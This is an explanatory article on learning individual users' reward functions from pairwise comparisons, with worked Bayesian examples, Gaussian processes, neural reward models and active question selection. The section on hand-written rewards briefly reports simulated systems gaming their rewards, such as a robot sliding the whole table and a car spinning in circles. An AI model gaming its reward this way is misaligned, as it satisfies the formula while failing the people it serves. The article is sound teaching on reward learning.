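# Learning a person's preferences from pairwise comparisons to personalise autonomous systems

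## What is learned, and why from comparisons

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons fits a machine's behaviour to a particular person. The machine shows the person two behaviours, the person says which is better, and a program uses a series of these answers to estimate what the person values. The machine then acts on the estimate. Researchers have used the method to tune exoskeletons (motorised frames that move or support a wearer's legs), robot arms, self-driving cars and language models.

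Two passengers in the same self-driving car may want different rides. One wants to arrive early and does not mind hard braking, while the other gets carsick. Both can recognise a good ride, but neither could write down how much speed they would give up for a smoother bend. The car's planning software needs such a figure because it chooses between possible manoeuvres by comparing numbers.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case with invented passengers whose preferences are formulas hidden from the car's planner. Alice's satisfaction at any moment is the car's speed in metres per second. Bob's is the speed, minus 2 times the forward acceleration or braking, minus 3 times the sideways acceleration, minus 4 times his motion sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting).

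Suppose Alice and Bob try two drives. On drive A, the car averages 24 m/s, its forward and sideways accelerations average 1 and 2 m/s², and Bob's sickness averages 1. On drive B, the car averages 20 m/s, both accelerations average 0.5 m/s², and Bob's sickness averages 0.5. Alice scores A at 24 and B at 20, so she picks A. Bob scores A at 24 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 12 and B at 20 − 1 − 1.5 − 2 = 15.5, so he picks B. Real passengers don't have such a formula to hand, but they can still pick the drive they prefer.

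### The terms

A **trajectory** is one complete stretch of behaviour that a person can judge, such as drive A, a lane change or a walking gait. A **feature** is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its average speed. The **weights** are the numbers that say how much each feature counts for a given person: 1, −2, −3 and −4 for Bob; 1, 0, 0 and 0 for Alice. A **reward function** is a rule that gives each trajectory a number, higher for behaviour the person likes more. In the simplest and commonest version, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use for a robot arm, the rule multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

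R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and w is the list of weights. Once an engineer has chosen the features, learning the reward function means learning w. Doubling all of Bob's weights would not change his choice between A and B, so systems usually fix the overall scale in advance. Mo and colleagues, for instance, make the weights sum to one.

A **query** is one question to the person about which of two options they prefer. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), each query shows two trajectories for the user's own car on a simulated stretch of road with one other car. The paper uses seven features: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a bonus for keeping to the right lane and a penalty for reversing.

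The engineer chooses the features, and the person's answers only set their weights. This limits the preferences that the model can represent. Mo and colleagues designed their third passenger, Zoey, to test how much this limit matters. She enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 on the scale, and then her satisfaction drops abruptly. A weighted sum of smooth features cannot reproduce that drop.

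### The loop

Learning proceeds in five steps, of which the first four repeat.

1. The system shows the person two trajectories, on a screen or by carrying them out.
2. It records which one the person chose.
3. It updates its **belief**, the probability distribution it holds over possible weights. If Bob picks B, weights that rank B above A gain probability and weights that rank A higher lose some. They do not drop to zero, since people make mistakes. How far they drop depends on the **choice model**, the assumed link between a person's reward function and the answers they give.
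4. It chooses the next pair, preferably one whose answer it cannot already predict.
5. It acts on the learned reward, by planning the trajectory that scores highest under its current estimate of the weights.

The procedure can be simple. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people walk on a treadmill while the exoskeleton applies two patterns of assistance. An experimenter asks "Do you prefer A or B?", and after 12 such questions the system selects a pattern. Mo and colleagues replace the question with a sensor in the car, which they assume can read the passenger's emotions. Their design counts the drive with the higher average emotion score as the preferred one. Passengers therefore don't have to remember and compare whole trips, but the method depends on the sensor's accuracy. In the simulation, formulas supply the emotion score, so it does not test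 the sensor on real passengers.

### Why not write the reward by hand, or ask for scores?

An engineer could instead set the weights by hand. Palan and colleagues describe how hand-written rewards went wrong in two simulations. A robot meant to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. An engineer can fix such a formula once somebody notices the fault. Personal taste makes the job much larger, because every user needs a different formula and the engineer cannot feel what the user feels. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, which used Atalante, an exoskeleton that walks for people with impaired legs. Engineers could already generate gaits that were stable or used little energy, but nobody understood how the settings used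 to generate them related to comfort.

Users could instead score each behaviour out of ten, but scoring requires a fixed standard. A passenger who gives the first ride a 7 may want to revise it after a much worse second one, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots and video games, and found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This finding came from their experience running the project, not from a controlled test on people. In a test with computer-generated feedback, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores for the simulated robots, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. Neither method did consistently better on the Atari games. So the advantage is clearest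 where behaviour is continuous and has no natural scale, which is largely true of gaits and driving.

### Why not copy the person?

Demonstrations are the more serious alternative to comparisons. A person drives the car or steers the robot, and a program works out which reward function would explain what they did. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. One long demonstration holds far more information than one choice between two options.

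Good demonstrations are hard to get, though. A robot arm of the kind Palan and colleagues used has seven joints. The remote controls for such arms are noisy and often have fewer directions of movement than the arm, so the demonstration ends up reflecting the person's difficulty with the controls. Someone who cannot walk without an exoskeleton cannot show it the gait they would like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that several different rewards can usually explain the same demonstration, and that a system that learns from demonstrations has trouble doing better than its teacher.

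Driving seems to be the exception, since most adults can demonstrate it competently, but they may not want a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, including merging, changing lanes behind a slowing car and turning at lights. In a second session, on a later date, the students rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They were not told that one of the styles was their own. The researchers also changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the recorded driving so that the students would not recognise it.

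After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers used measurements such as following distance and speed in a turn to score how defensive each style was. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and the preferred styles were on average significantly more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012).

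On each task, however, 80 to 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Their preferences correlated strongly with how defensively they thought they drove (r = 0.86) and much less with how they had actually driven (r = 0.40).

The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on the first task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The study included only 15 students, 12 of them under 25. They used a simulator that did not move and could choose from only four driving styles. The study also relied on ratings, which comparisons are meant to replace.

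A later experiment with better equipment had similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 drivers in Germany to ride along rural roads in a simulator with a motion system. Each driver experienced four driving styles, one of which imitated their own. Participants tended to prefer more passive driving, and the results did not support the hypothesis that people prefer their own style. Ten of the 42 dropped out with motion sickness, but they would probably have wanted the gentlest ride, so their absence is unlikely to have created the result.

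If this holds in real cars, imitating the owner's driving is the wrong goal, even if a system does it perfectly. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the machine's behaviour from the position they will be in when they use it, as a passenger or a wearer. Comparisons also allow for preferences that change with the situation, as preferences did from task to task in Basu and colleagues' data.

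### The price: one bit at a time

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. It carries the full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Twelve answers, the number in the hip exoskeleton trial, can distinguish at most 2¹² = 4,096 possibilities. That may be plenty for two or three weights, but it is very little for a reward function with thousands of adjustable numbers.

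The time and effort needed to obtain each bit of information depend on the machine. Christiano and colleagues showed people video clips of one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Each drive in Mo and colleagues' simulation lasts up to a minute, so a real passenger would spend up to two minutes on every pair. A person on a treadmill also has to exert physical effort.

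Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations, so they use both. A rough demonstration first narrows down the plausible weights, and comparisons then refine them. Fifteen people each spent about 30 minutes training a real robot arm to do a reaching task this way, and they rated the result above what the arm had learned from demonstrations alone. Most other methods for reducing the number of questions change the fourth step of the loop, the choice of what to ask.

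### From ranking stimuli to personal rewards

Psychologists were working with comparisons long before anyone used them to train robots. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, a method for placing things on a numerical scale using only people's judgements about pairs of them. Thurstone applied it to attitudes and values as well as to physical sensations. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo solved much the same problem to rate chess players in unfinished tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a model equivalent to Zermelo's in 1952, and the **Bradley–Terry model** is still the usual choice model.

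According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed in 2011 that such comparisons be used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Two papers from 2017 shaped much of the later work. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned weights for simulated driving and let the system design its own queries. Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-picked features and trained a neural network, an early **reward model**, to predict which clip people would prefer. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work, counts this as 900 bits of feedback, the maximum possible by the argument above.

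Christiano and colleagues' approach became a standard part of training language models. Unlike a system for the two passengers, it learns a single reward for everybody. Their contractors all judged the same task from the same short description. When the results fell short of those from computer-generated answers, Christiano and colleagues listed disagreement between contractors among the possible causes. Treating disagreement as a problem is reasonable for a backflip, because there is more or less one thing to get right. But the car has to learn how Alice's and Bob's preferences differ. If it pooled their answers, it would drive at a compromise speed, too slow for her and too rough for him.

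Learning a separate reward for each person avoids a compromise between different people's preferences, but each reward must then be learned from one person's answers. Many people together can provide hundreds or thousands of comparisons, while a single user will answer perhaps a dozen or two. Recent systems therefore tend to combine a large part shared by all users with a small personal part. *Drive My Way* (2026) gives a driving model a learned list of numbers for each user, whereas simpler designs offer a choice of aggressive, neutral or conservative driving. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) takes a similar approach for a language-model assistant. It uses a simulated population to learn the dimensions along which people's preferences vary, then learns from each user which way they lean on each dimension. Participants who saw a personalised and an ordinary reply side by side preferred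 the personalised one 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

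## How answers become a reward function

A user who answers only a dozen questions gives the system little to work with, so it needs a rule for how far each answer should shift its belief. The Bradley–Terry model provides one. It turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that the person picks one trajectory over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

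The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two trajectories with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

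Kaufmann and colleagues derive the formula from a simple picture of how people choose. The person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, A wins with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

and dividing top and bottom by e^R(A) gives the logistic formula. Normally distributed errors would be just as plausible. They lead to the probit model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. Part of the appeal of the Gumbel version is convenience, because it leaves a short formula that a computer can easily fit.

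With a linear reward, R(A) − R(B) equals w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)), so only the differences between A's and B's features matter. As Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* points out, fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, which any statistics package can run.

Logistic regression normally returns a single best set of weights. With only a dozen answers, many other sets may fit almost as well, and the result doesn't show this. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, there is no best fit, because doubling those weights always improves the fit by making every prediction more confident. Robotics researchers often keep a probability distribution over all possible weights instead.

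### One answer, worked through

Bayes' rule updates the belief after each answer:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". After the multiplication, the system rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the features are speed and the gap to the car ahead, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Drive A is fast and follows closely (1.0, 0.2), while Drive B is slower and leaves a larger gap (0.4, 0.9). This example allows only three pairs of weights to keep the arithmetic short. A passenger with weights (2, 0) cares only about speed, one with (0, 2) cares only about the gap, and one with (1, 1) cares about both equally. The system initially assigns each pair a probability of one third.

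For the speed lover, R(A) = 2 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.0 and R(B) = 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 0.77, so this passenger would pick A 77% of the time. The other two rows are calculated the same way.

| Weights (speed, gap) | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of A | Chance of B | Belief before | Belief after answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
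| (0, 2) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The passenger picks B. Multiplying each third by the chance of B gives 0.077, 0.267 and 0.175, which add up to 0.52. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column.

The probability of the speed-only candidate falls by more than half but not to zero, because even someone who cared only about speed would pick B about one time in four. The probability of the balanced candidate hardly changes, because it made the two answers almost equally likely. Uncertainty about the weights falls from 1.58 to 1.43 bits, so the answer provides about 0.15 bits of information, far below the maximum of one bit.

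The system starts the next question from the updated belief. Suppose it shows the same pair again and the passenger now picks A. The beliefs become 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43. The balanced candidate is now the most probable, because a passenger who barely prefers one drive to the other is the most likely to pick each of them once. The order of the two answers doesn't matter, because each update only multiplies the beliefs by the probabilities of the answer.

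This assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. It fails when a passenger gets bored or judges each drive against the previous one.

Repeating one pair also cannot distinguish between some sets of weights. Drive A beats B by 0.6 on speed and loses by 0.7 on the gap, so raising the speed weight by 0.7 and the gap weight by 0.6 leaves the difference in reward between them unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (1.7, 1.6) therefore predict the same answers for this pair. Only a pair that differs in some other way can separate them, which is one reason the choice of questions matters.

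### From three candidates to all of them

In practice, each weight can take any value. A driving simulator used by Bıyık and colleagues has four features: distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance to other cars. Trying 100 values for each weight would mean 100 million combinations, and seven features would mean 100 trillion. The system therefore stores its belief as a collection of sampled combinations, with likely ones appearing more often than unlikely ones.

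Bıyık and colleagues draw the samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Start from any allowed weights.
2. Propose a small random change to them.
3. For both the old and the new weights, multiply the starting belief by the chance of every answer so far. Divide the new result by the old one.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new weights. If it is less than 1, move with that probability and otherwise stay put.
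5. Record the current weights and go back to step 2, thousands of times.

In the three-candidate example, after the single answer B, a proposal to move from (1, 1) to (0, 2) has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.52, or about 1.5, so the algorithm always accepts it. A proposal to move from (1, 1) to (2, 0) has a ratio of 0.44, so the algorithm accepts it 44% of the time. In the long run, it is at the three candidates for 15%, 51% and 34% of its steps, which matches the exact belief. The algorithm never has to calculate the sum that Bayes' rule divides by, which is the hard part when the weights are continuous, because that sum cancels out of the ratio.

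Sadigh and colleagues also make sampling easier by using a log-concave distribution for the belief. It has only one peak, so the sampling can't get stuck at a minor one.

Some systems simplify the choice model to save time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) replace the logistic curve during sampling. Weights that agree with the answer get a score of 1, and weights that disagree get a score that shrinks exponentially with the size of the disagreement. In the example, this would give beliefs of about 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. The speed lover is still the least likely, but the passenger who strongly prefers B and the one who barely does now get the same belief.

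Once the samples exist, scoring a new trajectory takes one multiplication per feature for each sample. Linear rewards are popular largely because they are this easy to compute, though linearity isn't a finding about how people value things. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, describe it as a common assumption that keeps the Bayesian calculation manageable.

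This takes a modest number of answers. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues used simulated users to test a driving task, a spacecraft landing and a robot-arm task, with three or four features each. With comparisons alone, it took 30, 35 and 20 answers respectively to get as close to the true weights as with one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons. The demonstration sets the starting belief, which would otherwise treat all weights as equally likely. The simulated users answered exactly as the choice model assumes, so real people may need more questions.

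### Gaussian processes: letting the reward bend

In a linear reward, if more of a feature is good, even more of it is always better. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested this limitation in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. A robot arm played a version of mini-golf with eight targets, and each of 10 users gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the reward's two features. A linear reward can only rise or fall steadily with each feature, so its best shot always lies near a corner of the range, and it cannot represent a user whose favourite target is in the middle.

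An engineer could make the linear model work by adding features, such as the distance from the ball to each target. The reward only has to be linear in the features, which can be as complicated as the engineer likes. But the engineer would have to know in advance what form people's preferences take.

A **Gaussian process** learns the shape from the answers. It replaces the belief over weights with a belief over the rewards of all trajectories at once, starting from the assumption that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A formula called a kernel measures the similarity:

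k(A, B) = exp(−θ × ‖Φ(A) − Φ(B)‖²)

Here ‖Φ(A) − Φ(B)‖ is the distance between the two lists of features, and θ sets how quickly the similarity falls as this distance grows. Identical trajectories score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. With θ = 1, drives A and B from the example score 0.43.

If the user prefers one shot to another, the estimated reward rises for shots like the first and falls for shots like the second, while estimates for very different shots change little. The exact calculation is harder than in the linear case. The belief starts as a normal distribution, but multiplying it by the probability of each answer gives a distribution that isn't normal. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of rewards and fits a normal distribution around it. They chose it because it is faster than a more accurate alternative.

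Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of the test answers and the linear model 62%. On average, users rated the final shot from the Gaussian process 6.9 out of 9, and the one from the linear model 3.4. A Gaussian process trained on random questions scored 5.1 but predicted test answers no better than the linear model, so much of the gain in accuracy came from asking good questions.

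The researchers picked a mini-golf task that a linear reward cannot express, so we can infer little about driving or walking from the size of the gap. In their simulations of users with truly linear preferences, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. But a linear reward cannot express some real preferences either. For example, most people have a favourite walking speed somewhere between the slowest and fastest they can manage.

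Zoey, the invented passenger whose satisfaction collapses once her motion sickness reaches a threshold, would be harder to model. A Gaussian process could predict the fall in her reward if sickness were one of its features, but it would need her answers about rides on both sides of the threshold to locate the drop. It would also smooth out the drop, because it gives similar rides similar rewards.

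The method also gets slow with many features, and each added feature enlarges the space it has to explore. The researchers still had to pick the features by hand, though they no longer had to guess how each one affected the reward.

### Neural networks: learning the features too

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 needs no hand-picked features. It takes in what the simulated robot or game-playing program observes and does at each instant, and gives that instant a reward. Adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, and the two totals go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy, which for each answer is

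loss = −log P(the clip that the person chose)

The loss is 0.22 if the network gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.80, and 1.61 if it gave that clip only 0.20, so the loss is largest when the network is confident and wrong. When the person calls the clips equally good, the target probability is 0.5 for each. When the person cannot compare the clips, the system discards the pair.

This is fitted in the same way as logistic regression, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. It produces a single estimate of the reward, with no measure of uncertainty. As a rough substitute, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. The reward is uncertain where the three networks disagree.

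A second network, the **policy**, chooses each action, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts. While the policy trains on the latest version of the reward model, people compare clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers.

People have to keep comparing new clips because an improving policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally over and over.

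On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward. Human answers usually ranged from half as efficient as computer-generated ones to equally efficient. Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons and gave mixed results. The policy trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat a policy trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula.

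Current systems for real robots keep the Bradley–Terry loss but change the question people are asked. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that "which is better overall?" is often hard to answer. For example, a robot putting toast on a plate may touch the food with its gripper in one attempt, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. They let people name their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. A single network takes the criterion's name as an input and scores the whole trajectory on that criterion.

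For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair. Because they watched each pair of videos only once, each answer took about half as long as an overall comparison. Across four real tasks, the method beat the next-best approach by an average of 38 percentage points. But in one of the simulated tasks, it succeeded 84% of the time against 79% for a version trained on overall preferences, a gap within the margin of error.

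The policy takes a target score for each criterion as an input, so a user can change its behaviour without retraining it. In one test, the same policy put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user asked for. This is useful for personalisation because the robot could learn what "careful" means from many people, and each owner would only have to say how careful it should be.

### How much data each form needs

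The three forms of reward function differ in how much the user's answers must determine. A linear reward has only three or four weights to learn, and 15 to 35 answers can be enough. A Gaussian process learned a curved reward from 15 answers, but only over two features. A neural network can in principle represent almost any preference that depends on its inputs, but it needs hundreds or thousands of answers to learn the right one.

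Estimates of how many comparisons neural networks need vary a good deal. In their later paper on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues say tens of thousands are typical, but Christiano and colleagues managed with 700 to 5,500. The difficulty of the task presumably explains much of the difference. For Torne and colleagues, a few hundred pairs were enough for a real robot, possibly because they started from a network that already linked images to language.

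Even 700 comparisons would be too many for most individual users. With short video clips, they take about 35 minutes to an hour. If each comparison required a minute of walking in an exoskeleton, they would take almost 12 hours. This is why systems that learn from one person's answers alone mostly use linear rewards or Gaussian processes.

### What more answers cannot settle

However many comparisons a passenger makes, they cannot show whether the passenger enjoyed both drives in a pair or hated both. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes none of the differences R(A) − R(B), and so none of the predicted answers. Researchers therefore choose the reward's zero point by convention. Bıyık and colleagues set the reward at one arbitrary point to zero in their Gaussian process, and Christiano and colleagues shift the average reward to zero.

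The convention is harmless if the car only has to choose the best of several drives, but it matters if the passenger could also stay at home. The system can determine whether a drive is better than staying at home only if the comparisons included that option.

The constant can also cause problems when a reward adds up over time. An extra point per second cancels out when comparing two clips of equal length, but it adds 30 more points to a 60-second drive than to a 30-second one, so a planner could favour longer drives. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by giving every task a fixed length, though they did so because the way an episode ended could reveal what the task was.

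The scale of the reward is the other unknown. To see why, add the rationality coefficient β, which sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Weights of (2, 0) with β = 1, (1, 0) with β = 2, and (4, 0) with β = 0.5 all give drive A a 0.77 chance of being chosen. If the passenger compared A and B a million times, about 77% of the answers would be A. That share fixes the product of β and the reward difference at 1.2 but doesn't determine either number separately, and the same is true of every other pair. The answers therefore can't distinguish a passenger with mild preferences who answers carefully from one with strong preferences who answers carelessly.

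Fixing the scale in advance, as most systems do, can also limit how predictable a passenger can be in the model. Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, keep the length of the weight vector at or below 1. Rescaling the weights does not change which drive has the higher reward, but it does change the chance that the passenger picks it. With β = 1, weights of (1, 0) give drive A a 65% chance and weights of (4, 0) give it 92%. Under the length limit, no weights can give either drive more than a 72% chance. To represent a more decisive passenger, an engineer has to put the features on a larger scale or raise β.

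The unknown scale matters little for a single passenger. The answers still determine the ratio between the weights, such as how much speed the passenger would give up for a longer gap, and the best drive depends only on that ratio. The scale becomes a problem when Alice and Bob share the car. A planner that adds their rewards together will favour whoever has the larger weights, and we cannot tell from their answers whether Bob's weights are larger because he cares more or because he chooses more consistently.

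## Choosing which pairs to ask about

The passenger's answer about drives A and B reduced the uncertainty about the weights by only 0.15 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. At that rate, learning even two weights well would take a lot of questions, and few people will answer more than a few dozen. A different pair may reveal much more and take no longer to judge. Many systems therefore search for an informative pair before each question, which is called active learning. The search needs a way to score possible questions, and an early, popular score had a serious flaw.

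### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by **volume removal**. We can picture all the allowed weights as points in a ball. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every point on one side of a straight cut, and the best question would cut the ball in half.

For people who do make mistakes, the removed volume is the total probability lost when the system multiplies its belief by the chance of the answer, before it rescales the result. In the three-candidate example, the products after answer B added up to 0.52, so that answer removed 0.48. Answer A would have left 0.48 and removed 0.52. Before asking, the system averages over the two answers, weighting each by its probability:

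0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.4992

Sadigh and colleagues' program designed each pair from scratch, using only movements the cars could make. In simulated driving, it approached the true weights faster than methods that either did not select their questions or did not design them. The researchers also proved an upper limit on the number of questions needed.

Two years later, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that no pair can score higher than two copies of the same trajectory. Let p be the chance, averaged over the system's belief, that the person picks the first option. The score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is largest when p is 0.5. If the passenger sees drive A twice, p is 0.5 whatever their weights are, so the pair scores 0.5, more than the 0.4992 for A and B. But the answer is useless, because it halves the probability of all three candidates and rescaling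 then restores the original belief.

Palan and colleagues used a more cautious version of the score, which counts only the smaller of the two possible removals. It has the same flaw, because it gives the identical pair a higher score (0.5) than A and B (0.48).

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this was because the score has many local peaks, and the search usually stopped at one of them before reaching the useless global maximum.

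Nearly identical pairs can also be a problem. Suppose a household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be right. Under volume removal, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A perfectly accurate answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with **information gain**, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. It equals the difference between two terms:

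information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

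For drives A and B, the system gives answer A a 48% chance, so its uncertainty about the answer is almost exactly 1 bit. A passenger who cares only about speed would pick A 77% of the time, which is 0.78 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty is 0.72 bits for the gap-only passenger and 1.00 for the balanced one, so the average of the three is 0.83. The information gain is therefore 1.00 − 0.83 = 0.17 bits. This matches the direct calculation, in which answer A would reduce the uncertainty about the weights by 0.18 bits and answer B by 0.15.

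For the identical pair, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero. A pair with a starker trade-off has a much larger gain. Suppose drive C has the highest speed and the smallest gap on the scale (1, 0), and drive D has the lowest speed and the largest gap (0, 1). The speed-only passenger would pick C 88% of the time, the gap-only passenger would pick D 88% of the time, and the balanced passenger would be equally likely to pick either.

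| Pair | System's uncertainty (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.4992 |
| A and A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

Volume removal scores the best pair in the table no higher than the useless one, because it measures only the system's uncertainty. Information gain is no harder to compute, because the system can calculate either score from the same sampled weights.

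Both methods pick one question at a time without planning ahead, because finding the best whole series is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues show that a series chosen this way is guaranteed to provide at least 95% of the information in the best possible series if it has about three times as many questions. The guarantee assumes a finite pool of questions and exact calculations.

Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. Each task had 100 simulated users with random weights and a pool of 500,000 questions. With information gain, the users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on, when a wrong answer most harms the choice of later questions.

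They then tested both methods with people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each one was. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, although the difference between the methods was significant only in the two simulations.

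After the driving and tossing tasks, participants preferred the behaviour the system had learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left this comparison out for the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectory for the arm would have taken too long. The robot trial therefore supports the claim that the questions are easier, but it did not test whether they lead to better behaviour. Participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to help them answer consistently, so ordinary users may find both kinds of question harder.

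### When to stop asking

A system that always picks the best remaining question still has to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, measured in bits like the gain, and ask the best one only if

information gain − cost ≥ 0

Suppose the car can ask only about A and B or about C and D, and asks only if it would gain more than 0.25 bits. Asking about C and D would gain 0.32 bits, so the car asks about that pair. If the passenger picks D, asking about C and D again would gain only 0.20 bits, and asking about A and B only 0.10, so the car stops.

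Bıyık and colleagues prove that when no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either, because the questions overlap in what they reveal. This supports stopping at that point, but the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. In practice, the system chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and a surprising answer can leave it more uncertain than before.

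The cost can also vary from question to question. In their simulations, the researchers gave a lower cost to pairs whose trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since people may find such pairs easier to interpret. They set the basic cost using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the rule stopped the questions close to the best point in all four tasks. Setting the cost for real people is harder because their true weights are unknown, and someone has to decide how many bits of information justify, for example, another minute on a treadmill.

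### Reducing the wait

Searching for a good question takes computing time, and the person has to wait. In a study by Palan and colleagues, people training a robot arm waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained about the wait.

One solution is to choose several questions at once. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses batches of ten. Taking the ten questions with the highest information gain doesn't work well, because they are often nearly identical. Checking every possible set is also impractical, since there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200.

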